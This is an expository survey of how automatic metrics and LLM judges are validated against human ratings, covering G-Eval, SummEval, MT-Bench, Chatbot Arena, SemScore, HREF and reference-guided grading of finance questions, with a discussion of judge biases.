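G-Eval scores one quality at a time. The prompt starts with the task, rating a summary of a news article, and a definition of the quality. For coherence, it uses the human raters' definition, that a summary should build up into an organised whole and not be a heap of related facts. Liu and colleagues then added the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model write its own instructions. For coherence, it wrote three: read the article and find the main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. The finished prompt contains the task, the definition, these steps, the article, the summary and a form ending in "Coherence:", where the model fills in a number.

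G-Eval calls the generated steps a chain of thought, which usually means reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Here the model writes the steps before it sees any summary, and the form is for scores only, so the model never writes down any reasoning about the summary it is grading.

Whole-number scores produce many ties. One number, such as 3, often dominates, and the models tended to return whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Liu and colleagues therefore used the probabilities behind the answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so each score $s_i$ on the scale has a probability $p(s_i)$, and the final score is the weighted average:

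$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i)\,s_i$$

Suppose the probabilities for two summaries are as follows:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Summary B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.8 |

Summaries A and B would both get a 3 if the judge returned only its most likely score. Weighting each possible score by its probability puts A above B, because the next most likely score is 4 for A and 2 for B.

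OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers for each summary and used the share of answers that gave each score instead. For Summary A, the answers might be two 2s, twelve 3s and six 4s, which again average 3.2. But sampling adds noise, and with these probabilities the average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.13. That is small enough to rank A and B correctly nearly every time, but too large to reliably separate two summaries whose true scores differ by 0.1.

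### The SummEval comparison

The human ratings came from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which covers 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles and summaries of them by 16 systems from 2017 to 2019. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: coherence (whether the sentences form an organised whole), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence is well written), and relevance (whether the summary keeps to the important content). Later comparisons normally use the average of the experts' ratings.

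The metrics compared with G-Eval include BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses a pretrained text generator to compute how probable each word of one text is, given another text, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces UniEval, a network that answers questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" Its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This is the same weighting as in G-Eval, on a scale with only two values, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No".

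Neither of these metrics learns from human ratings, although Liu and colleagues describe both that way. Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval on 30,000 synthetic examples per dimension, half of them reference summaries and half damaged copies. They damaged coherence by replacing a sentence with one from a similar summary, consistency by changing numbers and names or swapping words for their opposites, and fluency by repeating, deleting or shuffling a run of words.

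The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, computed over each article's summaries and then averaged over the articles. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, had the highest average of the three ROUGE versions compared.

| Scorer | Compares the summary with | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | reference | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
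| BERTScore | reference | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| BARTScore | article (reference for relevance) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| UniEval | reference for some dimensions only | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | article | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | article | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

GPT-4 did best overall, but UniEval nearly matched it on coherence and beat the GPT-3.5 judge on every dimension. UniEval's network has fewer than a billion parameters, so in 2023 a large prompted model did not always score summaries better than a small specialised one. GPT-4's clearest lead was on relevance, which requires deciding what matters in the article.

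The two metrics that used only a reference did far worse, probably in large part because of the reference. BARTScore used a reference only for relevance, where it was just 0.04 ahead of BERTScore. It was 0.16 to 0.27 ahead on the three dimensions where it used the article. The references were also poor, so a summary could lose marks for being better than its reference. The experts rated the references lower on all four dimensions than a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences. Many were bullet points strung together, and some included links to other stories.

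More references did not give the embedding metric, BERTScore, an advantage either. Fabbri and colleagues also ranked whole systems, using 11 references per article. On relevance, the lexical metric chrF had a Kendall correlation of 0.59 with the experts, compared with 0.43 for BERTScore.

SummEval also favored the learned metrics because its summaries are of CNN and Daily Mail articles. UniEval's training data included articles from that source, and Yuan and colleagues offer a version of BARTScore fine-tuned on summaries from it. A second test used QAGS, in which people judged whether each summary sentence was factually consistent with the article. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the Spearman correlation with human judgments was 0.68 for BARTScore, 0.66 for UniEval and 0.69 for G-Eval with GPT-4. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, which reword the article more, the correlations were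 0.16, 0.49 and 0.54. The two smaller metrics were thus competitive with G-Eval on CNN and Daily Mail text, but BARTScore was unreliable on the BBC summaries.

### How much the procedure mattered

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. Averaged over the four dimensions, GPT-4's correlation was 0.536 with the full procedure, 0.519 without the probability weights and 0.520 without the generated steps. With a bare request for a score from 1 to 5, it was 0.465. Properly defining the task and the criterion thus seems to have mattered more than the weights or the generated steps.

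Even these small gains are uncertain. The paper reports an average of 0.514 for the full procedure, which does not match its figures for the separate dimensions. *OpeNLGauge* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) lists GPT-4's fluency correlation as 0.455 instead of 0.506. With that figure, the average calculated from the separate dimensions would fall to 0.523, leaving almost no benefit from either refinement. Weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its average from 0.35 to 0.41, perhaps because Liu and colleagues had its actual token probabilities instead of estimates from 20 samples.

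By Kendall's correlation, weighting even seems to hurt. GPT-4's figure for coherence was 0.457 with weights and 0.472 without. Liu and colleagues blame ties, and a small example shows how this can happen. One article's 16 summaries make 120 pairs. If people's scores have no ties and a scorer puts 84 pairs in the right order and 36 in the wrong one, $\tau_b$ is 0.40. Now suppose that rounding the scores creates ties in 60 of these pairs, on which the scorer was close to guessing, with 31 right and 29 wrong. That leaves 53 right and 7 wrong, so

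$$\tau_b=\frac{53-7}{\sqrt{60\times 120}}=0.54$$

The rounded scores contain less information, but their correlation is higher.

Later figures also suggest that the model matters more than the procedure. In a comparison by Kartáč and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 0.51 on SummEval when asked directly for a rating, against 0.52 for G-Eval. The direct request scored higher than G-Eval on QAGS (0.64 against 0.61) and on Topical-Chat, a set of rated dialogue replies (0.75 against 0.59). The versions of GPT-4 may have differed, but these figures show no consistent advantage from G-Eval's extra steps.

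### Other tasks and other judges

A judge that works on news summaries may fail on other tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with over 70,000 rated items. They call the collection JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench. Where possible, they gave the models the human raters' instructions, and told the models to answer without explanation. The table shows Spearman correlations for some of the datasets with graded scores. The human ceiling is the correlation between one rater's scores and the raters' combined scores. It is probably a little too high, since the combined scores seem to include that rater's own.

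| What the judge rated | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x22B | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on school maths problems (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | 0.82 | 0.81 | – |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.35 | 0.54 | – |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
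| Dialogue replies (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| English–German translations, 2023 | 0.22 | 0.23 | – |

GPT-4o was above the human ceiling on recipes and close to it on one set of news summaries, but at less than half of it on dialogue. The ceilings for recipes and Persona Chat dialogues are nearly the same, so difficulty for people does not explain the gap. No model was best on every dataset, and on SummEval GPT-4o was well behind the open-weight model Mixtral.

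Results for labels varied even more. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on ordinary instruction-following comparisons and −0.24 on conversations that people had rated for safety. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor safety results partly to guardrails, which can make the models refuse to answer. But the researchers replaced invalid answers with random labels, which would only pull kappa towards zero, so the negative values suggest that the models also applied a different standard of safety from the raters.

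Asking the models to reason first, showing them examples or rewording the prompt did not systematically improve their results. On the graded tasks, all the models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts rely more on surface features, which models also pick up. The models also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-written text, but the two groups of datasets involve different tasks, which may explain the difference.

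The older metrics are no more consistent. Oliva and colleagues reviewed all three families of scorer and found that studies of ROUGE disagree even about which version to use. One study of news summaries found that ROUGE-1, which counts single words, was the worst version and ROUGE-4 the best, while a later study on other data found ROUGE-1 the best. For medical notes, the results for both lexical and embedding metrics changed with the reference text. In one broad comparison, LLM judges correlated better with people than the older metrics did, but the correlations were still low to moderate and varied widely.

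Oliva and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to how metrics are validated, because researchers test each new one on different tasks, with different raters and correlation measures. A correlation of 0.5 in one paper and 0.4 in another is therefore weak evidence about which scorer is better. Some scorers are still better than others, since the differences on the same SummEval summaries were large. But anyone using a scorer on a new task should first check it against some human ratings from that task, as Bavaresco and colleagues also recommend.

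### A smaller judge that explains its scores

Kartáč and colleagues built OpeNLGauge to get similar scores, with reasons, from a smaller model. They started with five open-weight models of 27 to 123 billion parameters. Each model marks the errors in a text, explains them and rates their severity from 1 to 5, then grades the text from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". The final score is the average of the five grades, and a sixth model merges the lists of errors. They used this ensemble to annotate about 38,000 examples containing texts from more than 100 systems. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to reproduce the annotations. Training took six hours on one graphics processor and needed no human ratings.

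This training raised the small model's average correlation on SummEval from 0.19 to 0.50, compared with 0.53 for the ensemble and 0.52 for G-Eval with GPT-4. On QAGS the trained model reached 0.65, slightly above G-Eval's 0.61. Some of the training examples were summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the test material was again fairly similar to the training data, although the articles themselves were different.

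The explanations were less reliable than the scores. Five experts checked the errors that the models marked in 40 reports on basketball games, a kind of text that was not in the training data. For the small model, 72% of the marked passages contained a real error, but only 39% of the explanations were fully correct. For the ensemble, the figures were 83% and 63%. An explanation can help a reader find a mistake, but a plausible one is not good evidence that the score is right.

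### Old ratings and newer summaries

SummEval is still in use. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tests 17 open-weight judges on it, prompting each one for a single whole number from 1 to 5. But SummEval's ratings are noisy, and the systems that wrote its summaries are very weak by today's standards.

The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.41 at first. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they reconsidered their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores, so some of the increase may just be experts moving towards their colleagues' scores. The crowd workers' averages had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports near-zero agreement from an attempt to use the same four dimensions, and keeps only coherence and consistency.

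Automatic scorers also have trouble separating the dimensions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that LLM judges often interpret criteria in their own way and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. G-Eval's steps for coherence have the same flaw, since they include checking whether the summary covers the main points, which is a matter of relevance. A version of UniEval trained only for relevance had a correlation of 0.543 with people's coherence ratings, compared with 0.546 for the version trained for coherence. This may be partly because the two versions were trained on similar kinds of synthetic damage. Still, a judge's "coherence" score may be largely a general impression of quality.

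Random noise in the ratings lowers every scorer's correlation, so it can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better than ROUGE on the same summaries. A more serious problem is that the systems that wrote the summaries are old. In one summary, an incident was "caught on camera camera camera", and a few systems often invented facts. Twelve of the systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, so the correlations on that dimension depend heavily on the few bad ones. A scorer that catches repeated words and invented facts may not help much in choosing between two fluent, accurate summaries that differ mainly in emphasis.

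Reference-based metrics look worse on newer data. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2022 study of news summaries in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries, but reference-based metrics scored them lower than the others. This would be expected if GPT-3's summaries were better than the references.

Liu and colleagues also ran G-Eval on summaries by GPT-3.5 and by freelance writers. It scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher even where people preferred the writers', which may be a sign of self-preference. But the raters hardly agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.07. If we treat this loosely as the correlation between two raters, even a scorer that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with a single rater at only $\sqrt{0.07}=0.26$. Averaging ten raters per summary would raise this limit to about 0.66. Showing convincingly that a judge does well on modern summaries would therefore take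 many more ratings per summary than the three expert ratings in SummEval.

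## Instruction following: SemScore, HREF and the judges of chat assistants

People ask chat assistants for anything from a poem about tacos to the rise in sales between two months, so no single definition of quality fits every reply. Researchers therefore usually ask people which of two replies is better and test whether a scorer picks the same one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two well-known collections of these choices.

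### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, to GPT-4, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. On Chatbot Arena, users vote on replies to their own questions. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and Arena (2026), the company that now runs it, reports more than 82 million.

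Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and two weaker models judge the same kind of answer pairs. The table gives the share of these pairs on which two raters agree, using only the first question of each two-question MT-Bench set. The first column includes ties, and counts a judge's verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. The second column excludes both kinds of tie.

| Raters | Ties included | Clear preferences only |
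|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 and a person, Arena | 53% | 84% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

The paper's main claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, holds in both columns. But the well-known 85% agreement figure covers only about two thirds of the comparisons, and leaving out ties makes weak judges look better. On Arena, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were within four points of GPT-4 on clear preferences but ten or eleven points behind with ties included, largely because their verdicts depended more on the order of the answers.

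Many of the pairs were also easy to judge because the six models were very unequal. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The 85% is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge can choose between two good assistants. The assistants in Han and Kim's study were all strong 2025 models, which may partly explain why the judges in that study agreed so much less with voters.

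### Order, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed the pair of answers to three LLM judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of questions, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When the order changed a verdict, all three mostly favoured the answer shown first. The test was hard because the answers were so similar that even people might not be able to tell them apart.

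The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match, which doubles the cost. Randomizing the order of the answers is cheaper and removes the bias from averages over many prompts, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. Adding three example judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive.

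Newer judges are much less sensitive to the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven LLM judges by changing one thing about a pair of answers at a time. They counted how many verdicts changed and subtracted how many changed when they sent the same prompt again. After this correction, swapping the answers changed at least 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and at most 6 for the five judges from 2026. Judging each pair in both orders is still worthwhile, because between 11% and 21% of each judge's verdicts in Han and Kim's study were inconsistent across the two orders, although some of this is probably random variation.

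Length bias has changed too. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each by putting a reworded copy of the list in front of it, which added nothing new. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. The five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to mark padded answers down instead, and all five rejected some answers that had been the better ones before the padding. This may not be a fault, because both answers in these pairs were correct and the better one was only clearer, an advantage that padding could remove.

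Judges also differ in how they treat length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler, yet still preferred a complete answer to one with its ending cut off. One common remedy, length-controlled AlpacaEval, uses regression to estimate what the verdicts would have been if the answers were equally long. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes length bias as persistent despite such corrections. A correction also has to suit the judge, since one designed for a judge that favours long answers could make a judge like Sonnet 4 worse.

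Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure because the judge's answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to call this a bias. Arena reported in September 2026 that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early tests for not separating self-preference from real differences in quality.

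Questions with checkable answers can separate the two. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that much of the self-preference of capable models is justified, because their answers are better. Harmful self-preference remains on questions the judge got wrong. It is more pronounced there in stronger models, though they get fewer questions wrong. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful kind.

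Another way is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller, so hiding the names is not much of a remedy. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried disguising the style of the answers. They found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse it.

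Using a judge from another company is not a reliable solution either. Han and Kim compared each judge's scores with the voters', on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is 0. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its company's systems down. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.25 higher than voters did. A majority vote of all five judges ranked the systems no better than the best single judge. Han and Kim also cite an Arena analysis of 1,460 comparisons, in which twelve judges matched the voter's choice in only 60.6% of the cases where they were unanimous. Part of that disagreement must come from the noise in a single person's vote.

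Lukassen and colleagues found that even the 2026 judges often turned against the better answer after it gained an invented citation or an emotional tone. The judges may have been partly right, since an invented citation is a defect and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. The same study tested eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, but all eight had a clear position bias, and an emotional rewrite of the better answer cut a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges are still open to deliberate manipulation, and that how well they resist it depends heavily on the prompt and the model.

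### SemScore: a cosine against twelve models

An embedding metric has no position bias, because it scores each candidate separately, but it does need a reference. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *SEMSCORE*, tested a very simple one on 252 instructions that ranged from blog posts to coding and logic problems, each with a reference written by an expert. SemScore is the cosine between the vectors $e(c)$ and $e(r)$ that a bi-encoder, trained on a billion sentence pairs, gives the candidate $c$ and the reference $r$:

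$$\text{SemScore}(c,r)=\frac{e(c)\cdot e(r)}{\lVert e(c)\rVert\,\lVert e(r)\rVert}$$

Twelve models answered the instructions. People had already rated eight of them from A to D in an earlier study. Aynetdinov and Akbik added GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA and Alpaca. One expert did most of the new rating, and a second checked a sample. They averaged each model's metric scores over all the instructions and correlated these averages with the human averages.

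| Scorer | Models | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 12 | 0.879 | 0.970 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 11 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 11 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| BERTScore | 12 | 0.848 | 0.944 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5-instruct | 12 | 0.840 | 0.911 |
| ROUGE-L | 12 | 0.788 | 0.933 |
| BLEU | 12 | 0.667 | 0.865 |
| BLEURT | 12 | 0.485 | 0.485 |

These are system-level figures over very few models. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a Kendall correlation of 0.879 means SemScore ordered 62 of them correctly. BERTScore ordered 61 correctly, and even the lexical metric ROUGE-L ordered 59. The comparison is still encouraging for small networks, since SemScore's has 12 layers and the one BERTScore uses here has 48.

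The G-Eval figures with 11 models are not directly comparable with the others. To avoid self-preference, Aynetdinov and Akbik left out the answers of whichever model was the judge. SemScore ranked GPT-4 first, as people did, so leaving GPT-4 out removes 11 pairs that SemScore had right. Its correlation on the remaining 55 pairs is

$$\tau=\frac{51-4}{55}=0.855$$

which is exactly the figure reported for G-Eval with GPT-4. (The ranking printed for G-Eval has five wrong pairs, which would give 0.82.) This experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that either one ranks assistants better.

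The test was also fairly easy, because the models ranged from GPT-3 and LLaMA without instruction training to GPT-4. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search systems, warns that a larger and more varied set of systems makes a high rank correlation easier to reach, even for a judge that can't separate the best systems. Two of SemScore's four errors were among the six possible pairs of the four models people ranked highest.

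BLEURT did worst in the table. It ranked first a version of GPT-3 without instruction training, which people ranked eleventh. BLEURT was trained on ratings of translations, so this is probably another case of a trained metric failing on text unlike its training data.

### Good rankings, poor choices

High system-level agreement doesn't guarantee good choices between two answers to one prompt. With enough prompts, even a metric that is close to guessing on each one can rank assistants correctly. Suppose people prefer assistant A's answer to assistant B's on 60% of prompts. A metric gives A the higher score on 55% of prompts, but which prompts these are has nothing to do with which answers are better. The metric and a person then agree on

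$$0.55\times0.60+0.45\times0.40=0.51$$

of the prompts, which is hardly better than guessing. Yet over 252 prompts, A would win more than half of the metric's comparisons with a probability of about 94%, and over 1,000 prompts it would almost certainly do so. A slight general tendency to score A higher, perhaps because A's style is closer to that of the references, is enough to get the ranking right.

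*Judging the Judges* (2024) compared how judges and people ranked nine models. Several judges that agreed poorly with people on single answers still ranked the models much as people did. A simple program that checks whether the answer contains the reference also ranked them much as people did.

Even a response-level correlation can mislead if it pools answers to different prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score, from 0 to 100, four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer found the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random. It achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer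 would give.

The reason is that some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model. These differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. If $r_b$ is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, the overall correlation splits into two parts:

$$0.47=r_b\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}+0.27\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}$$

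The second term is only 0.06, so nearly all of the 0.47 reflects which prompts got good answers. That does not help in choosing among answers to the same prompt, or in training, where rewards also depend on differences between those answers.

Ties made matters worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs that shared a prompt. When Landesberg showed it two answers at once, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the 61% figure. The labels are scores stored with the dataset, which the paper does not trace to human votes.

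### HREF: choosing between two answers

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested embedding metrics and judges on this harder task, using human choices. They used 438 instructions in 11 categories, each with a human-written reference. For each instruction, they sampled answers from four of 32 models, two longer and two shorter than an answer by Llama 3.1 405B, and paired each with that answer. Four people chose the better answer in each of the 1,752 pairs without seeing the reference.

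The embedding metric picks the answer whose vector, from the pretrained network RoBERTa-Large, is closer to the reference's. ROUGE picks the answer that shares more words with the reference. The best judge was Llama 3.1 70B, with or without the reference in its prompt. A scorer's agreement is how often it matches the most common choice among three of the four people, averaged over all four groups of three. The human ceiling is how often the fourth person matches that choice. All figures are percentages.

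| Task | ROUGE | Embedding metric | Judge without reference | Judge with reference | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Open questions | 57.3 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.5 |
| Closed questions | 70.3 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 71.9 |
| Extraction | 65.0 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| Generation | 58.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 66.3 |
| Rewriting | 70.4 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
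| Summarisation | 55.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Classification | 50.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Fact checking | 70.3 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Multi-document synthesis | 61.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 61.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| All | 60.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 67.0 |

Picking at random gives 48.2% overall. The embedding metric closes about three quarters of the gap between that and the human ceiling, and the judge without a reference closes nearly all of it. The metric did better than the original GPT-4 without a reference (59.4%) and about as well as GPT-4 with one (62.6%). Training on sentence similarity helped a great deal on short answers, so the metric might do better still with a network trained that way, like SemScore's, although the judges are now old too.

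Lyu and colleagues combined the methods by using the best one for each category. They used the judge with the reference for seven categories, the judge without it for brainstorming and summarisation, and the embedding metric for open questions and fact checking. The combination agrees with people 69.4% of the time, which is higher than the rate at which one person agrees with the others. This figure is probably a little too high, because they chose the methods using the same votes they computed it from. Categories average only about 40 instructions, so differences of a few points between methods within one category may be due to chance.

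### What one reference tells about different tasks

A single reference is most informative when there is essentially one right answer. Closed questions in HREF come with a passage that contains the answer. For example, one question asks for the first type of anaesthesia used in surgery, and the passage points to ether. A good answer has to match the reference on that fact, and even ROUGE comes close to the human ceiling on closed questions. Adding the reference to the judge's prompt raised its agreement with people by 8 points on closed questions and by 7 on reasoning over numbers, the two largest gains in any category.

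Brainstorming is the opposite case. If someone asks what to look for when buying a car, one good list might cover mileage and service history, and another safety and fuel costs. How closely one list matches the other doesn't measure its quality. The embedding metric scored 48%, about the same as guessing, and the judge did slightly worse with the reference than without it.

Rewriting falls in between. A reasonable rewrite keeps the meaning of the original, so the candidates should have similar vectors and differ in their wording. That may be why ROUGE, at 70%, did better than the embedding metric, at 65%. If the instruction is to put a sentence into the active voice, the good answers also share most of their words. The judge did better than both even without the reference, presumably because it can check directly whether the answer follows the instruction.

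The openness of a task does not fully explain how useful a reference is, though. In Generation, the embedding metric matched the judge that had no reference, and the judge gained 6 points when given one, even though the category includes requests such as a poem about tacos, for which a single reference should be nearly useless. A reference may indicate the length, format and level of detail that people expect, and a judge can use it as an example of a good answer without requiring the candidate to resemble it.

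It also matters who wrote the reference. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the human references with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the judges agreed less with people, but ROUGE and the embedding metric agreed more. Their explanation is that models write in similar styles, so a human reference differs from every candidate in ways unrelated to quality, which distorts a simple similarity score. The difference in style apparently doesn't interfere with the judges' scoring when the human text is only there for guidance. But when Lyu and colleagues asked the judges to choose between a model's answer and the human one, all of them strongly preferred the model's.

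The embedding metric's advantage on open questions, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG, is doubtful. People tended to prefer the shorter answer to these questions, and always picking it would have agreed with them 61.6% of the time, slightly more than the metric's 60.5%. By scoring closeness to a brief human reference, the metric may therefore have measured little more than brevity. The same doubt applies to the open questions in Lyu and colleagues' full benchmark of 4,258 instructions, where they used the metric to compare each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 405B. On open questions, the small 2023 model GPT4All-13B-snoozy had a win rate of 90%, compared with 59% for Mistral Large. Across all tasks, their win rates were 10% and 48%.

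## Expert questions: what a judge gains from seeing a reference

Showing the judge a reference raised its agreement with people by less than two points overall on the everyday instructions in HREF. A reference should help much more when the judge can't answer the question on its own. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with questions that need professional knowledge of business and finance.

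### Finance questions and their graders

Finance professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, each with a full reference answer. Writing and checking a question with its reference took about an hour. In one example, somebody takes out a two-year telephone lease on 1 April, paying $3,000 at once and $9,000 at the end of each year. The model has to work out the effect on the accounts to 31 December. The reference spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. An answer could explain the accounting rule fluently and still give the $3,000 payment as the expense.

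Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which came with references written by GPT-4. They corrected the 15 references that were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers against the reference, and any mistake made the whole answer incorrect. The finance professionals marked the answers to their own questions. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers without a clear majority, which left 1,036 answers to grade individually and 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

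Five of the six models served as judges. Krumdick and colleagues also tested lexical metrics, five embedding metrics and five reward models, which are LLMs trained to predict human preferences, on the pairs. When given an expert reference, even the worst judge beat the best of these other graders. Without a reference, some judges did no better than the lexical metrics, which had one.

### Judges that don't know the answer

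The experts also marked the judges' own answers, so the results can be split by whether the judge answered the question correctly. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judges and the experts for answers graded one at a time.

| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Judge was right: expert reference | Judge was wrong: no reference | Judge was wrong: its own answer as reference | Judge was wrong: expert reference |
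|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions the judge had got wrong, its verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. The expert reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81, so these questions could be graded. Having the judge write its own reference first did not work as well. On the pairs, this lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, whereas the expert reference gave a kappa of 0.83.

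GPT-4o's kappa was 0.81 on questions it had got wrong and 0.59 on those it had got right, but this doesn't mean that it grades hard questions better. Most models probably answered the easier questions correctly, and when nearly all the answers are correct, a few grading errors lower kappa a great deal. The 0.81 also has a margin of error of 0.13.

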